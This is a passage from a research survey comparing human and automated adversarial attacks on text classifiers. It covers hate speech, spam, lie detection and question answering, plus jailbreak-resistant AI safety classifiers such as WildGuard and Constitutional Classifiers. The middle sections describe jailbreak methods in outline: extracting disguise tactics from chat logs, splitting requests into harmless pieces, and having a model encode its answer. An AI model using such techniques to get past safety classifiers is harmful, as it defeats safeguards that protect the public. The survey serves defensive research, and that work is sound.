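Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, came closer to separating the effects. They tested a German hate speech classifier in four rounds, each with a different source of texts. In the first round, annotators wrote their own attacks. In the second, they mostly checked machine translations of Vidgen and colleagues' texts. In the third, they checked newspaper sentences that the classifier had labelled hateful, nearly all of them wrongly. In the fourth, they mainly made contrasting edits.

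The researchers then added 800 texts from one round at a time to the original training data and tested the result on the German version of HateCheck. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| 800 texts added | All of HateCheck | Neutral statements about a group | Implicit abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' own attacks | +2.8 | +46.4 | −3.4 |
| Translated attacks | +1.2 | −31.4 | +23.4 |
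| Newspaper sentences | −2.1 | +45.0 | −31.0 |
| Contrasting edits | +1.3 | +57.9 | −30.3 |
| A mixture of all four | +9.8 | +55.0 | +3.4 |

The newspaper sentences, which were not written to fool a classifier, reduced false alarms on neutral statements about as much as the annotators' attacks did. To correct that weakness, the classifier needed harmless counterexamples, regardless of who wrote them. The newspaper sentences also made it worse at detecting implicit abuse, probably because almost none of them were hateful. The translated attacks, which were mostly hateful, improved detection of implicit abuse but increased false alarms on neutral statements.

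The mixture did much better than any single source. Its balance of labels was similar to that of the annotators' own attacks, so variety is a more likely explanation than label balance. Adding all 7,701 training texts raised accuracy by 12.2 points, only a little more than adding 800 mixed ones did. Performance on ordinary posts and comments fell slightly when the translated texts were included. The experiment lacks a comparison with 800 ordinary posts that annotators had labelled equally carefully.

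### Free writing compared with single-word edits

These projects gave people much more freedom than the film-review experiment. Someone who is only allowed to replace words can't add "not", ask a rhetorical question or rely on an earlier message. A word-substitution attack therefore can't reproduce most of the strategies in these datasets, even if it copies the crowdworkers' synonyms. Measures such as cosine distance and the frequency gap don't apply, because a text written from scratch has no original to compare it with.

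Validity is also defined differently here, because there is no original label to preserve. A text is valid if other people agree with the label the writer intended. In the first round of Vidgen and colleagues' project, a second annotator disputed 1,011 texts, or about 9%, and experts excluded 385 of them. By contrast, 42% of the successful human attacks on film reviews lost the original sentiment. It is probably easier to write an insult that readers recognise than to edit a review so that it misleads a classifier but still expresses the same opinion.

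But annotators agreed less as the texts became more realistic. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, fell from 0.815 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth. Some of the later successful attacks may therefore be texts whose correct label is open to dispute.

Small automatic edits can exploit a much narrower weakness. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) examined attacks that reduced toxicity classifiers' accuracy to almost zero. Switching off a single attention head, one of the many components that determine how a model combines words, restored up to 70.4 percentage points of RoBERTa's accuracy under attack on one dataset. There it worked at least as well as adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the training data. On another dataset, adversarial training worked better. Switching off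 one component seems unlikely to help as much against attacks that combine irony, negation and context.

### Newer models and newer attacks

Researchers still use Vidgen and colleagues' texts, mostly for testing. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) gave them to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with the dataset's definition of hate. Without training for the task, the model reached a macro F1 of 89.7 on these texts and 97.6 on HateCheck. Both datasets have been public for years, so the model may have seen them before. Even so, a leading language model now has little difficulty with attacks that people wrote against a RoBERTa classifier in 2020.

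The same study found that the official split between training and test data had separated contrasting edits from their originals. The researchers removed 14.7% of the training texts to correct this. The overlap may have distorted earlier results in either direction, since a classifier that memorised a training text would mislabel its near-copy in the test set.

They also trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on about 28,000 of the human attacks and, separately, on about 26,000 ordinary comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. On HateCheck, the model trained on attacks scored 84.5. The model trained on ordinary comments scored 27.3, barely above the 23.8 that a classifier would get by calling every text harmless. Because the two training datasets were similar in size, this is further evidence that quantity doesn't explain the gains, although the datasets also differ in their definitions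 and their share of hateful texts. The 84.5 was the only case of a classifier doing well on a dataset other than its own, and people had written both the attacks and HateCheck to expose classifiers' weaknesses.

*Hatevolution* (2025) warns that repeated training on attacks risks creating unrealistic data. Vidgen and colleagues had already seen this in their second round, when some annotators wrote implausible texts to fit their pivots.

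*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by collecting 5,002 posts that had got past moderation on Chinese platforms until users reported them. Experts labelled each post's original meaning and the strategy its writer had used. Further training on ordinary moderation data gave moderation models little or no protection against attacks that adapt to each decision. The attacks' success rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1% for one small language model and rose slightly for two others.

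## Human tactics in the training of AI safety classifiers

Classifiers now also guard language models. One can check a user's request before the model answers, and another can check the answer before the user sees it. People often try to get forbidden answers, such as instructions for making a weapon, by disguising their requests, which is called jailbreaking. Many users do this on their own initiative, so their conversation logs are a large record of human attack strategies.

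### Tactics from real conversations

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues, in *WildTeaming at Scale*, drew on two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Their system, WildTeaming, extracts users' tactics and reuses them in new attacks. They built its list of tactics in four steps:

1. They took conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and kept the requests that got a harmful answer from a model with light safety training. This left about 16,850 requests.
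2. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics by hand.
3. GPT-4 went through all the requests, separated what each user wanted from the way they disguised it, and named any new tactics it found.
4. They grouped tactics with similar definitions by comparing sentence vectors, which reduced 105,438 examples to 5,688 groups.

The tactics people used include humour and changes of style, format and genre. The researchers didn't compare successful requests with failed ones, so the list doesn't show which tactics worked.

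They also counted tactics in attacks by PAIR, an algorithm that uses a language model to write and revise jailbreaks. They found only 162 groups of tactics, but they examined only 400 of PAIR's requests. A fairer comparison is the average number of tactics per request, which was 6.3 for users and 4.6 for PAIR.

To create an attack, WildTeaming picks several tactics from the list, mostly at random, and a language model rewrites a plain harmful request to include them. Two filters discard rewrites that are off topic or are no longer harmful requests. The filters serve the same purpose as the similarity limits in word-substitution attacks.

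WildTeaming, which uses human tactics, was only slightly better than PAIR at finding one successful attack per request. It got harmful answers from GPT-4 for 79.9% of 159 test requests, compared with 78.6% for PAIR. Its advantage was larger when Jiang and colleagues measured how often each method found one, two, three, four or five clearly different successful attacks within 30 attempts. Averaged over these five counts, WildTeaming succeeded 60.1% of the time and PAIR 44.9%. The human tactics may not explain this gap, because WildTeaming samples new combinations of tactics while PAIR keeps revising its earlier attempts. Giving WildTeaming tactics invented by a language model would separate the two explanations.

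### Training on recombined tactics

Jiang and colleagues then used WildTeaming to build WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 requests with suitable answers. GPT-4 wrote some 50,000 plain harmful requests and as many harmless ones that sound suspicious. With WildTeaming, language models used tactics supplied by people to turn these into about 83,000 disguised harmful requests and 79,000 disguised harmless ones.

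To test the data, the researchers trained Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, on 300,000 general examples and various kinds of safety data. All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Older jailbreak templates answered | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
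| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Earlier public datasets | 66.0 | 67.7 | 27.3 | 0.4 |
| WildJailbreak, all four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| Plain requests only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |

Training on plain requests did little to protect the model against disguised ones. Training on harmful requests alone made it refuse more than half of the disguised harmless requests, presumably because it had learned to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. The German hate speech project found a similar need for harmless counterexamples.

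The 1.7% overstates the model's robustness because WildTeaming also produced the disguised test requests. The older templates, which people wrote and shared, are a more independent test, although some may also appear in the conversations that supplied the tactics. Training on the full dataset reduced harmful answers on these templates from 66.0% to 14.0%.

The side effects were small. On a separate test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 8.4% to 8.8%. One measure of general ability fell slightly and another rose.

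The experiment shows that disguised examples are useful in training. It doesn't show that the tactics have to come from people, because it had no comparison with the same number of requests disguised using machine-invented tactics.

### WildGuard

WildJailbreak is training data for the language model itself. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used WildTeaming to train a separate classifier, which predicts whether a request is harmful, whether an answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

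About 47% of WildGuard's 86,759 training examples contain requests that WildTeaming disguised using tactics collected from real users' chats with language models. Only 2% are requests from real users, and 11% come from earlier annotator-written datasets. Language models wrote the rest without the collected tactics.

Rao and colleagues removed one source of training data at a time and retrained the classifier. Without the disguised requests, its F1 score on disguised test requests fell from 85.5 to 77.1, while its average on five public tests fell only from 86.1 to 84.6. Removing the 1,888 real requests barely affected the score on disguised requests but lowered the score on ToxicChat, a test made of real users' requests, by 10.3 points. A small number of texts written by people can therefore greatly improve a classifier's performance on similar texts.

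The researchers also used WildGuard to filter the requests and answers of a chat model that was easy to jailbreak. The share of successful jailbreaks fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, and the share of disguised harmless requests that the model refused rose from zero to 0.4%. With Llama Guard 2, an earlier classifier, 53.1% of jailbreaks succeeded. But WildTeaming had produced these test requests too, which gave WildGuard an advantage over classifiers that had never trained on WildTeaming's style of attack.

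### Constitutional Classifiers

The AI company Anthropic started from written rules instead of a collection of attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The rules, called a constitution, list kinds of content the system should block and kinds it should allow. A language model writes requests and answers for each kind, and these become the training data. One classifier checks requests, while the other checks answers as the language model writes them and can stop an answer partway through.

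The researchers add human tactics to the training data in two ways. They vary the synthetic texts by translating them, paraphrasing them or applying known jailbreak techniques. They also give a language model descriptions of known techniques and ask it to write new attacks. These machine-written attacks and a similar number of harmless questions together made up less than 2% of the training data. The researchers left both out of a later version because the harmless questions were too close to the forbidden topics and made the labels less reliable.

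Many of the machine-written attacks produced harmful answers that didn't address the original question, and training on these attacks made the classifiers worse. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with those of a model without safeguards.

Adding more kinds of variation generally helped the classifiers catch more attacks at a fixed false-alarm rate. The variations included translation and paraphrase, so this result can't be credited to jailbreak techniques alone. Before turning to classifiers, the researchers had trained a language model directly on successful attacks, but the protection didn't carry over reliably, for example from ordinary text to code.

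### Paying people to break the classifiers

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version through a bug bounty, a programme that pays for reported weaknesses. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. The aim was to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a domain.

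None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports contained more than six such answers. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained more than five.

However, this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so no company could have offered it to the public. The result shows that a very strict classifier can withstand determined human attackers, but it does not show that a classifier lenient enough for public use can do the same.

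In most of the best reports, participants took advantage of the scoring. Some reworded the questions until they seemed harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to cover many of the expected points. When the researchers gave a sample of the participants' requests to a model without safeguards, only about 16% got a harmful answer. The researchers think participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, much as crowdworkers often did with the film reviews.

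On the same sample, ordinary safety training reduced the attack success rate from 16% to 14%, adding the request classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system for blocking chemical weapons content, with a longer list of harmless topics. It blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the language model alone. Some of these attempts used techniques that were not in the training data, but the bounty participants never attacked this system.

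In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased computing costs by a modest 23.7%. They affected people with legitimate chemistry questions more. They wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, but only 1.5% of those in an easier test.

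### The 2026 version

Further human testing exposed two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an "exchange classifier" that reads the request and the answer together.

The developers changed the classifier's input but trained it in almost the same way. An ordinary request classifier worked as an exchange classifier without special training, and the training data still came from a constitution. In this case, human attacks seem to have influenced the design of the system more than its training data.

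Human attacks had some influence elsewhere. In one version, the researchers set the threshold of a preliminary classifier so that it flagged nearly all the examples from Anthropic's internal tests. They also compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose exchanges had never been in the training data. This implies that they had trained on other people's attacks at some point, but the paper doesn't give the amount.

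Exchange classifiers need more compute because a larger model processes every answer. The final system reduces this compute with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers the guarded language model has already computed. The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four systems. They recorded a serious weakness when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, and those answers were at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards.

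| System | Human testers' queries | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per million queries | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Linear probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

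Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that made it answer all eight questions. They had found four such attacks on the oldest system, after 27 hours of work on average, and one on the first exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

The ranking is less certain than it looks because the counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal about four serious weaknesses on average, and the chance of finding at most one would be about one in nine. The three newer systems together had eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, which is stronger evidence of an improvement over the oldest. But the researchers replaced four of the questions and raised the rewards between tests, and the systems guarded different language models.

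The drop in added compute is much clearer. If the oldest system needed about 24% more compute, as the 2025 version did, the final one would need less than 1% more. The improvement in refusals is harder to interpret because most of it didn't come from the new design. The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the researchers' own version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%.

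Disguising requests and answers also makes a language model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on a model that normally answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A jailbreak can therefore get past a classifier and still produce a poor answer, although the difference between the two attacks suggests that people may find others that reduce accuracy less.

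*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier whose developers also generate its training data from a constitution. They finalize the constitution before producing any examples, and it covers both harmful uses and legitimate ones, such as journalism and support for victims. By contrast, Sharma and colleagues recommend updating the constitution regularly as tests reveal weaknesses, so human attacks can also influence the training data through these updates.

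### People and programs as testers

Programs can try far more attacks than people can. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges on Crucible, a platform for attacking language models. Automated attempts had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. But only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and those users may have been more skilled than the rest. Some may also have worked out a solution by hand before writing a program to apply it. The challenges tested language models in general, so the gap could differ for safety classifiers.

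People and programs also find different weaknesses. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), people often miss strange-looking inputs that algorithms find when they have access to a model's internals. Automated methods have failed to find some human strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns, and these strategies often work on other models too. The same paper cites evidence that the strongest language models now attack about as well as experienced human testers, so this difference may not last.

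These comparisons measure how well people and programs attack, not whose attacks make better training data. To test that directly, researchers would collect equal numbers of human and machine-written attacks, check both sets equally carefully for validity, train a separate classifier on each, and then have new people attack both classifiers. None of the papers here reports such a test.

People and programs often work together to develop attacks. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), a survey, describes systems in which people select or filter machine-written attacks, and others in which software helps people find weaknesses. Some participants in Anthropic's 2025 bounty used language models to develop their attacks. In the 2026 tests, nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two exchange classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme found one with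 considerable effort and automated tools.

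## Whether the strategies carry over to other tasks and models

The crowdworkers showed their habits, such as choosing fairly close and fairly common substitutes, while altering film reviews to fool a single RoBERTa classifier. People may attack other classifiers differently, automated attacks built on human methods may not work on other tasks, and training on human attack data may not help a classifier handle text from an unfamiliar source.

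### People rewriting true and false stories

The experiment most similar to the film-review one targeted a lie detector. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to rewrite one personal story each. The stories came from Hippocorpus, a public collection in which some writers described a recent event in their lives and others invented a story from a short summary of such an event.

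The target classifier was ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, which the researchers trained to tell true stories from invented ones. It labelled 78% of the test stories correctly. People had up to ten attempts to make it call a true story deceptive or an invented one truthful. They could rewrite the whole text but had to keep its meaning and stay within 20 words of its original length. After each attempt they saw the classifier's label and confidence, but no saliency map. Llama 3.3, an open language model, made another 330 attacks with the same instructions and feedback.

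| Attacker | Invented stories relabelled truthful (%) | True stories relabelled deceptive (%) | Average attempts for a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7 | 52.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 |

People succeeded about as often as the crowdworkers who edited film reviews, and with fewer submissions. This time, no saliency map added hidden queries. But rewriting a whole text gives an attacker far more freedom than replacing single words, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable.

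The result also weakens the argument that imitating people makes automated attacks more efficient. Llama had no record of human attacks to copy, yet it needed no more attempts than people did. The difference in average attempts isn't statistically significant once the analysis allows for some stories being easier to attack than others. People spent a median of 26 minutes on the whole session, which covered one story.

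To test validity on this task, Pfründer and colleagues asked 349 raters whether each version followed realistically from a summary of the original story. Asking for the original label would have shown little, because readers can rarely tell a lie from the truth. On a scale from 1 to 5, the originals averaged 3.56, Llama's versions 3.66 and people's versions 3.15. The researchers dropped the 70 lowest-rated human versions, and the success rates above cover the remaining 223. Counting the dropped versions as failures would lower people's overall success rate from 52% to about 40%.

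People had the same weakness with film reviews. Pfründer and colleagues write that the human edits in that experiment were valid more often than the algorithms', but the published figures indicate the opposite.

### What people changed in the stories

After the task, participants described their strategy in a few sentences, and a program sorted the answers into four groups. The published counts make it possible to compare the success of each group:

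| Reported strategy | People | Flipped the label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing details | 49 | 73 |
| Making the story sound more or less authentic | 29 | 55 |
| Changing the emotion | 63 | 49 |
| General rephrasing | 82 | 41 |

Changing the emotion is the nearest equivalent to changing sentiment words, and it worked about as well as the average strategy. One participant wrote that a neighbour "dropped dead" instead of "passed away", hoping that a callous tone would suggest a liar. Changing details worked better. Another participant removed specifics such as the food so that the story would seem less like a real memory.

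This comparison of successes with failures is more useful than a list of habits, but it can't establish that changing details caused the success, because people chose their own strategies and knew whether they had succeeded when they described them.

People edited stories differently depending on whether they wanted them to look true or false. One measure adds up words about perception, place, time and emotion, then subtracts words about thinking, such as those for reasoning or doubt. Psychologists expect true memories to score higher. On average, people raised the score by 0.8 points when they wanted a story to look true and lowered it by 3.0 when they wanted it to look false. Llama raised it by more than two points in both cases, which may be why it almost never made a true story look false. The analysis didn't compare these changes between successful and failed attacks, so it's unclear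 whether the changes helped fool the classifier.

Some of the success came from paraphrasing alone. When the researchers asked Llama only to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning deception, its first attempt flipped the label of 35.4% of invented stories. Asking it to make them look truthful raised this to 53.8%. No group of people paraphrased the stories without trying to fool the classifier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of people's strategies from the effect of rewriting.

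The classifier may also have learned more about these stories than about lying. Its accuracy was between 51% and 59% on four other collections of true and deceptive statements. Pfründer and colleagues acknowledge that people may have exploited quirks of one classifier, and they suggest attacking several classifiers trained on different datasets.

One result does support the earlier prediction that human attacks are harder to detect. The researchers trained simple programs to separate rewritten stories from originals, using measures such as sentence count and the share of nouns. The programs were right 99% to 100% of the time for Llama's versions, but only 70% to 77% of the time for people's. Llama changed the texts much more, for example by using longer words. A different prompt might make its versions harder to detect.

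### Finding the words that carry the label

Changing sentiment words makes sense for film reviews because those words are evidence for the label, most readers recognise them, and lexicons list them. For another task, an attacker would instead change the words that the classifier treats as evidence for a class, but may not know which words those are.

Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, trained a simple lie detector on the Hippocorpus stories. It only counts words and short phrases, and its ten most important terms included "ago", "year", "recent", "day", "also" and "last". Few people trying to disguise a lie would think of adding "also". Several of the other terms concern dates, which even a good lexicon of words about honesty would have missed. They may be important because people who remember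 an event are more likely to say when it happened.

The researchers asked GPT-4o, a language model, to make 262 invented stories look truthful. For one set of rewrites, they gave the model the ten terms and the classifier's confidence in each story. For the other, they told it that human readers would treat detail as a sign of truth. Readers then rated how detailed each story was, and the classifier labelled the same stories.

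| Invented stories | Classifier's accuracy (%) | Readers' separation of true from invented stories (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 64 | 0.30 |
| Rewritten to fool the classifier | 51 | 0.36 |
| Rewritten to fool readers | 63 | −0.04 |

Here d is the gap between the average ratings of true and invented stories, measured in standard deviations, so zero means the ratings didn't separate them. Each set of rewrites fooled only its intended judge. The accuracy figures include the true stories, which nobody altered. The share of invented stories that the classifier caught fell from 80% to 55% when GPT-4o had the list of terms.

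This limits how far human tactics can carry over. A tactic for influencing people will fool a classifier only if the classifier relies on the same cues as a reader. Readers and classifiers share many cues for sentiment, such as "awful" and "great", but they shared far fewer on these stories. Pfründer and colleagues' participants could at least learn what worked from the classifier's feedback, while the GPT-4o prompt contained information about the classifier that a real attacker would rarely have.

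The rewrites seem to have kept the content of the stories. Another 244 people rated how realistically each version followed from its summary, and the averages were 3.89 for the originals, 3.85 for the versions aimed at the classifier and 3.83 for those aimed at readers.

### Automating a spammer's trick

Spam filtering is a much older case of researchers turning a real attackers' tactic into an algorithm. By 2005, spammers often added innocent words to their messages to make them look like ordinary mail. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many such words it takes to get a message past naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters, both trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled.

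Both filters give every word a weight and add up the weights of the words in a message. In the naive Bayes filter, the weight of word i is

wᵢ = log [P(word i | spam) / P(word i | legitimate mail)].

The filter blocks a message if the sum of its words' weights is above a threshold, and words that are more common in legitimate mail have negative weights. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message was 1 point above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 would get half of the blocked spam through. If each added word had a weight of −0.02, the spammer would need 50 words.

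The table compares several ways of choosing the words. The ranges cover four collections of ordinary English, including news articles and online discussions.

| Choice of words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Queries to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | no number is enough | no number is enough | 0 |
| Common words in ordinary English | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 | 0 |
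| Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 | 0 |
| Words that queries show to be helpful | 59 | 20 | 3,083–4,262 |
| The most helpful words that queries can find | 29 | 9 | 61,982–68,987 |

Adding random words made a message look more like spam to the filters, so copying this habit of human spammers would have made the attack less effective. According to Lowd and Meek, many spammers already added random words, and the filters had therefore learned to associate them with spam.

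Comparing ordinary English with spam worked much better and needed no queries, but the best source of ordinary English depended on the filter. News articles gave the best list against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy. An attacker who couldn't test the filter wouldn't know which list to use.

An attacker who can query the filter starts with a legitimate message and changes it one word at a time into a spam message until the filter blocks it, which leaves the message just over the threshold. The attacker then adds dictionary words to it one by one, and any word that gets the message through is helpful. To find the strongest ones, the attacker also adds a spam-like word, so that only words with larger negative weights still get the message through. The attack needs only the filter's label, not a confidence score.

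Human attackers came up with the idea of adding innocent words, and the algorithm chose which words to add. As with the misspellings from online comments, much of the attack's strength comes from the search. The search takes a lot of computation, but a spammer can reuse the same list on millions of messages, whereas a rewritten film review works only once.

Adding words to an advertisement is also less likely to make the attack invalid than adding them to a film review. An advertisement is still an advertisement when unrelated words follow it, although Lowd and Meek didn't ask readers about the altered messages. Adding enough words like "excellent" and "moving" to a hostile film review would change what it says.

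Retraining the spam filters removed almost all of the damage. Lowd and Meek altered the spam in half of their 10,000 test messages, gave those messages extra weight and retrained the filters. Before retraining, word lists found through queries had cut the amount of blocked spam by 63% to nearly 100%. Afterwards, the filters blocked about as much of the altered spam as they had of the original spam.

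That result is far better than adversarial training usually achieves against word-substitution attacks. One likely reason is that the attack drew every added word from a list of only 1,000, so the same words kept appearing. But an attacker can find new words, and Lowd and Meek say the defence depends on retraining the filter faster than spammers update their lists.

### Sentiment attacks without the word limit

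People can also approach the same task differently when they have more freedom. In *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers wrote sentences to fool a sentiment model and were not limited to replacing words. Some workers wrote from scratch, and others edited a sentence from a real review. Five people then labelled each sentence as positive, negative, neutral or mixed.

Potts and colleagues warn that individual workers tend to find a strategy and repeat it. Vidgen and colleagues banned templates because of the same problem. Giving workers a real sentence to edit helped somewhat, as the edited sentences were closer to natural ones in length and variety of words.

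The attacks also reduced the performance of a model that the workers hadn't targeted. An earlier RoBERTa model, trained without any of the new data, had an average F1 score of 56.8 over the three classes on the workers' sentences, compared with between 72.2 and 79.7 on three standard collections of reviews. Most of the fall was in the positive and negative classes, so the difficulty of recognising neutral sentences can't fully explain it. However, the targeted model had learned from much of the same public data, so the two models probably shared weaknesses.

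Potts and colleagues also found difficult sentences that nobody had written as attacks. They searched eight million Yelp reviews, favouring sentences for which the earlier model's prediction did not match the reviewer's star rating. For example, the model classified "I was very mistaken, it was much more!" as negative, while four of five readers judged it positive. Searching existing text can therefore reveal some of the same kinds of failure without recording human attack strategies.

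### Misspellings on Google's services

The misspellings that people use in abusive comments carried over to two quite different tasks. *Perturbations in the Wild* reports tests of ANTHRO on commercial Google services that label the sentiment and topic of a text.

| Attack | Success rate on sentiment (%) | Success rate on topics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 80 | 93 |
| ANTHRO combined with TextBugger | 86 | 100 |

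An attack can use misspellings whatever the classifier's labels mean. It can replace "hilarious" with "Hi-Larious" if the word is important to a sentiment classifier, and it can also misspell a word that identifies a text as about sport or science. The attack finds these words by querying the classifier, so nobody has to compile a new lexicon for each task. Much of ANTHRO's collection also consists of harmless words, although most of its sources are collections of abusive text.

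The table doesn't include TextBugger alone, so we can't tell how much the human spellings added to the combined attack. The services also distinguish capital from small letters, which favours ANTHRO, as it did against RoBERTa. The results date from 2022, and Google may have changed both services since then, as it changed Perspective.

### Other languages

An attack can be harder to move to another language than to another task. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on sentiment classifiers for Bangla, which has more than 230 million speakers but few of the thesauruses and other word resources that English attacks use. A scoring rule based on the crowdworkers' habits would need Bangla word frequencies, suitable word vectors and perhaps a sentiment lexicon.

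Word substitution itself carried over. Ahmed and colleagues compared TextFooler and BAE with three attacks they designed to preserve meaning: paraphrasing a text, translating it into English and back, and replacing important words with a language model's suggestions. TextFooler and BAE were more effective, and BAE reached a success rate of 54.2%. Adversarial training with examples from all the attacks made each attack less successful across five classifiers.

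Algorithms made all of these attacks, so the results don't show whether Bangla speakers would choose close and common substitutes, as the English-speaking crowdworkers did. Bangla speakers might use other tactics, since they often mix in another language or spell words in Latin letters when they write.

### Training on attacks and testing on unfamiliar text

Even when people find new weaknesses, training on their attacks may improve a model only against similar attacks. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. The task was to find the answer to a question in a short Wikipedia passage, not to classify text, but the design avoids several problems that make the studies of abuse detectors hard to interpret.

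The researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. Two groups wrote questions to fool a model, either BERT or a similar model called ELECTRA, and earned a bonus of 15 cents for each success. The third wrote ordinary questions without a model. Everyone worked from the same pool of passages, received the same basic pay and wrote five questions per passage.

Kaushik and colleagues made three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained questions from the group attacking BERT that had fooled it. The second contained questions chosen at random from the same group, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third contained ordinary questions about the same passages. The table shows the percentage of questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right after training on each set.

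| Training questions | Questions that fooled BERT | Ordinary questions | Questions from an earlier dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 49.2 | 67.9 | 41.4 |
| All attempts, sampled at random | 48.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| Ordinary questions | 42.9 | 74.4 | 51.0 |

Training RoBERTa on successful attacks helped it with other successful attacks but made it worse at everything else in the table. Training it on the random sample helped nearly as much against attacks and did much less harm, so keeping only the successes seems to cause most of the damage. Those questions may be less varied, or more of them may be confusing or have wrong reference answers, which can also make a model appear to fail.

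Trying to fool BERT made people's questions only slightly harder for RoBERTa. Before training on any of the new questions, RoBERTa answered 32.7% of the ordinary ones exactly and 28.6% of a random sample from people attacking BERT, but only 7.3% of the questions that had actually fooled BERT. Attacks on one model can thus carry over to another, but selecting the questions that fooled BERT mattered much more than asking people to try to fool it. The people trying to fool a model asked more questions that required reasoning with numbers, which shows how much a human strategy depends on the task.

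The researchers also tested RoBERTa on three sets of questions that Bartolo and colleagues had collected by having people attack other models. It scored 6 to 9 percentage points higher after training on successful attacks than after training on ordinary questions. However, models trained on attacks usually did worse on 12 varied datasets that weren't built around these attacks.

Mixing old and new data reduced the harm. When Kaushik and colleagues added each of the three new sets to 23,100 older training questions, RoBERTa scored about 73% on the earlier dataset each time. They also describe a project by Nie and colleagues on judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which mixing ordinary and adversarial examples improved results on the original test.

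The abuse detectors fit this pattern better than their main reported gains suggest. Dinan and colleagues' classifier trained on attacks did worse on ordinary messages than the one trained on ordinary messages. HateCheck tests many of the weaknesses that Vidgen and colleagues' annotators targeted. Training on human attacks is therefore a reasonable defence if a classifier will face similar attacks, but it can't replace training on varied ordinary text.

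### Large language models as classifiers

Most of the target classifiers in these studies are fairly small models that researchers trained for one task. A company can now instead give a large language model a definition of the classes and ask it to label each text. GPT-6 Sol did well this way on Vidgen and colleagues' texts, but those are old attacks on another model. People who attacked GPT-6 Sol directly could look for weaknesses specific to it.

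A fairer test would repeat Pfründer and colleagues' experiment with a language model as the target. People trying to fool the model would see its label after each attempt, and readers would check whether the edits kept the meaning. Another group would paraphrase the same texts without trying to fool the model, and comparing the two groups would show how much the attackers' strategies contributed.

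### The cases compared

The table includes film reviews and offensive messages from earlier sections for comparison.

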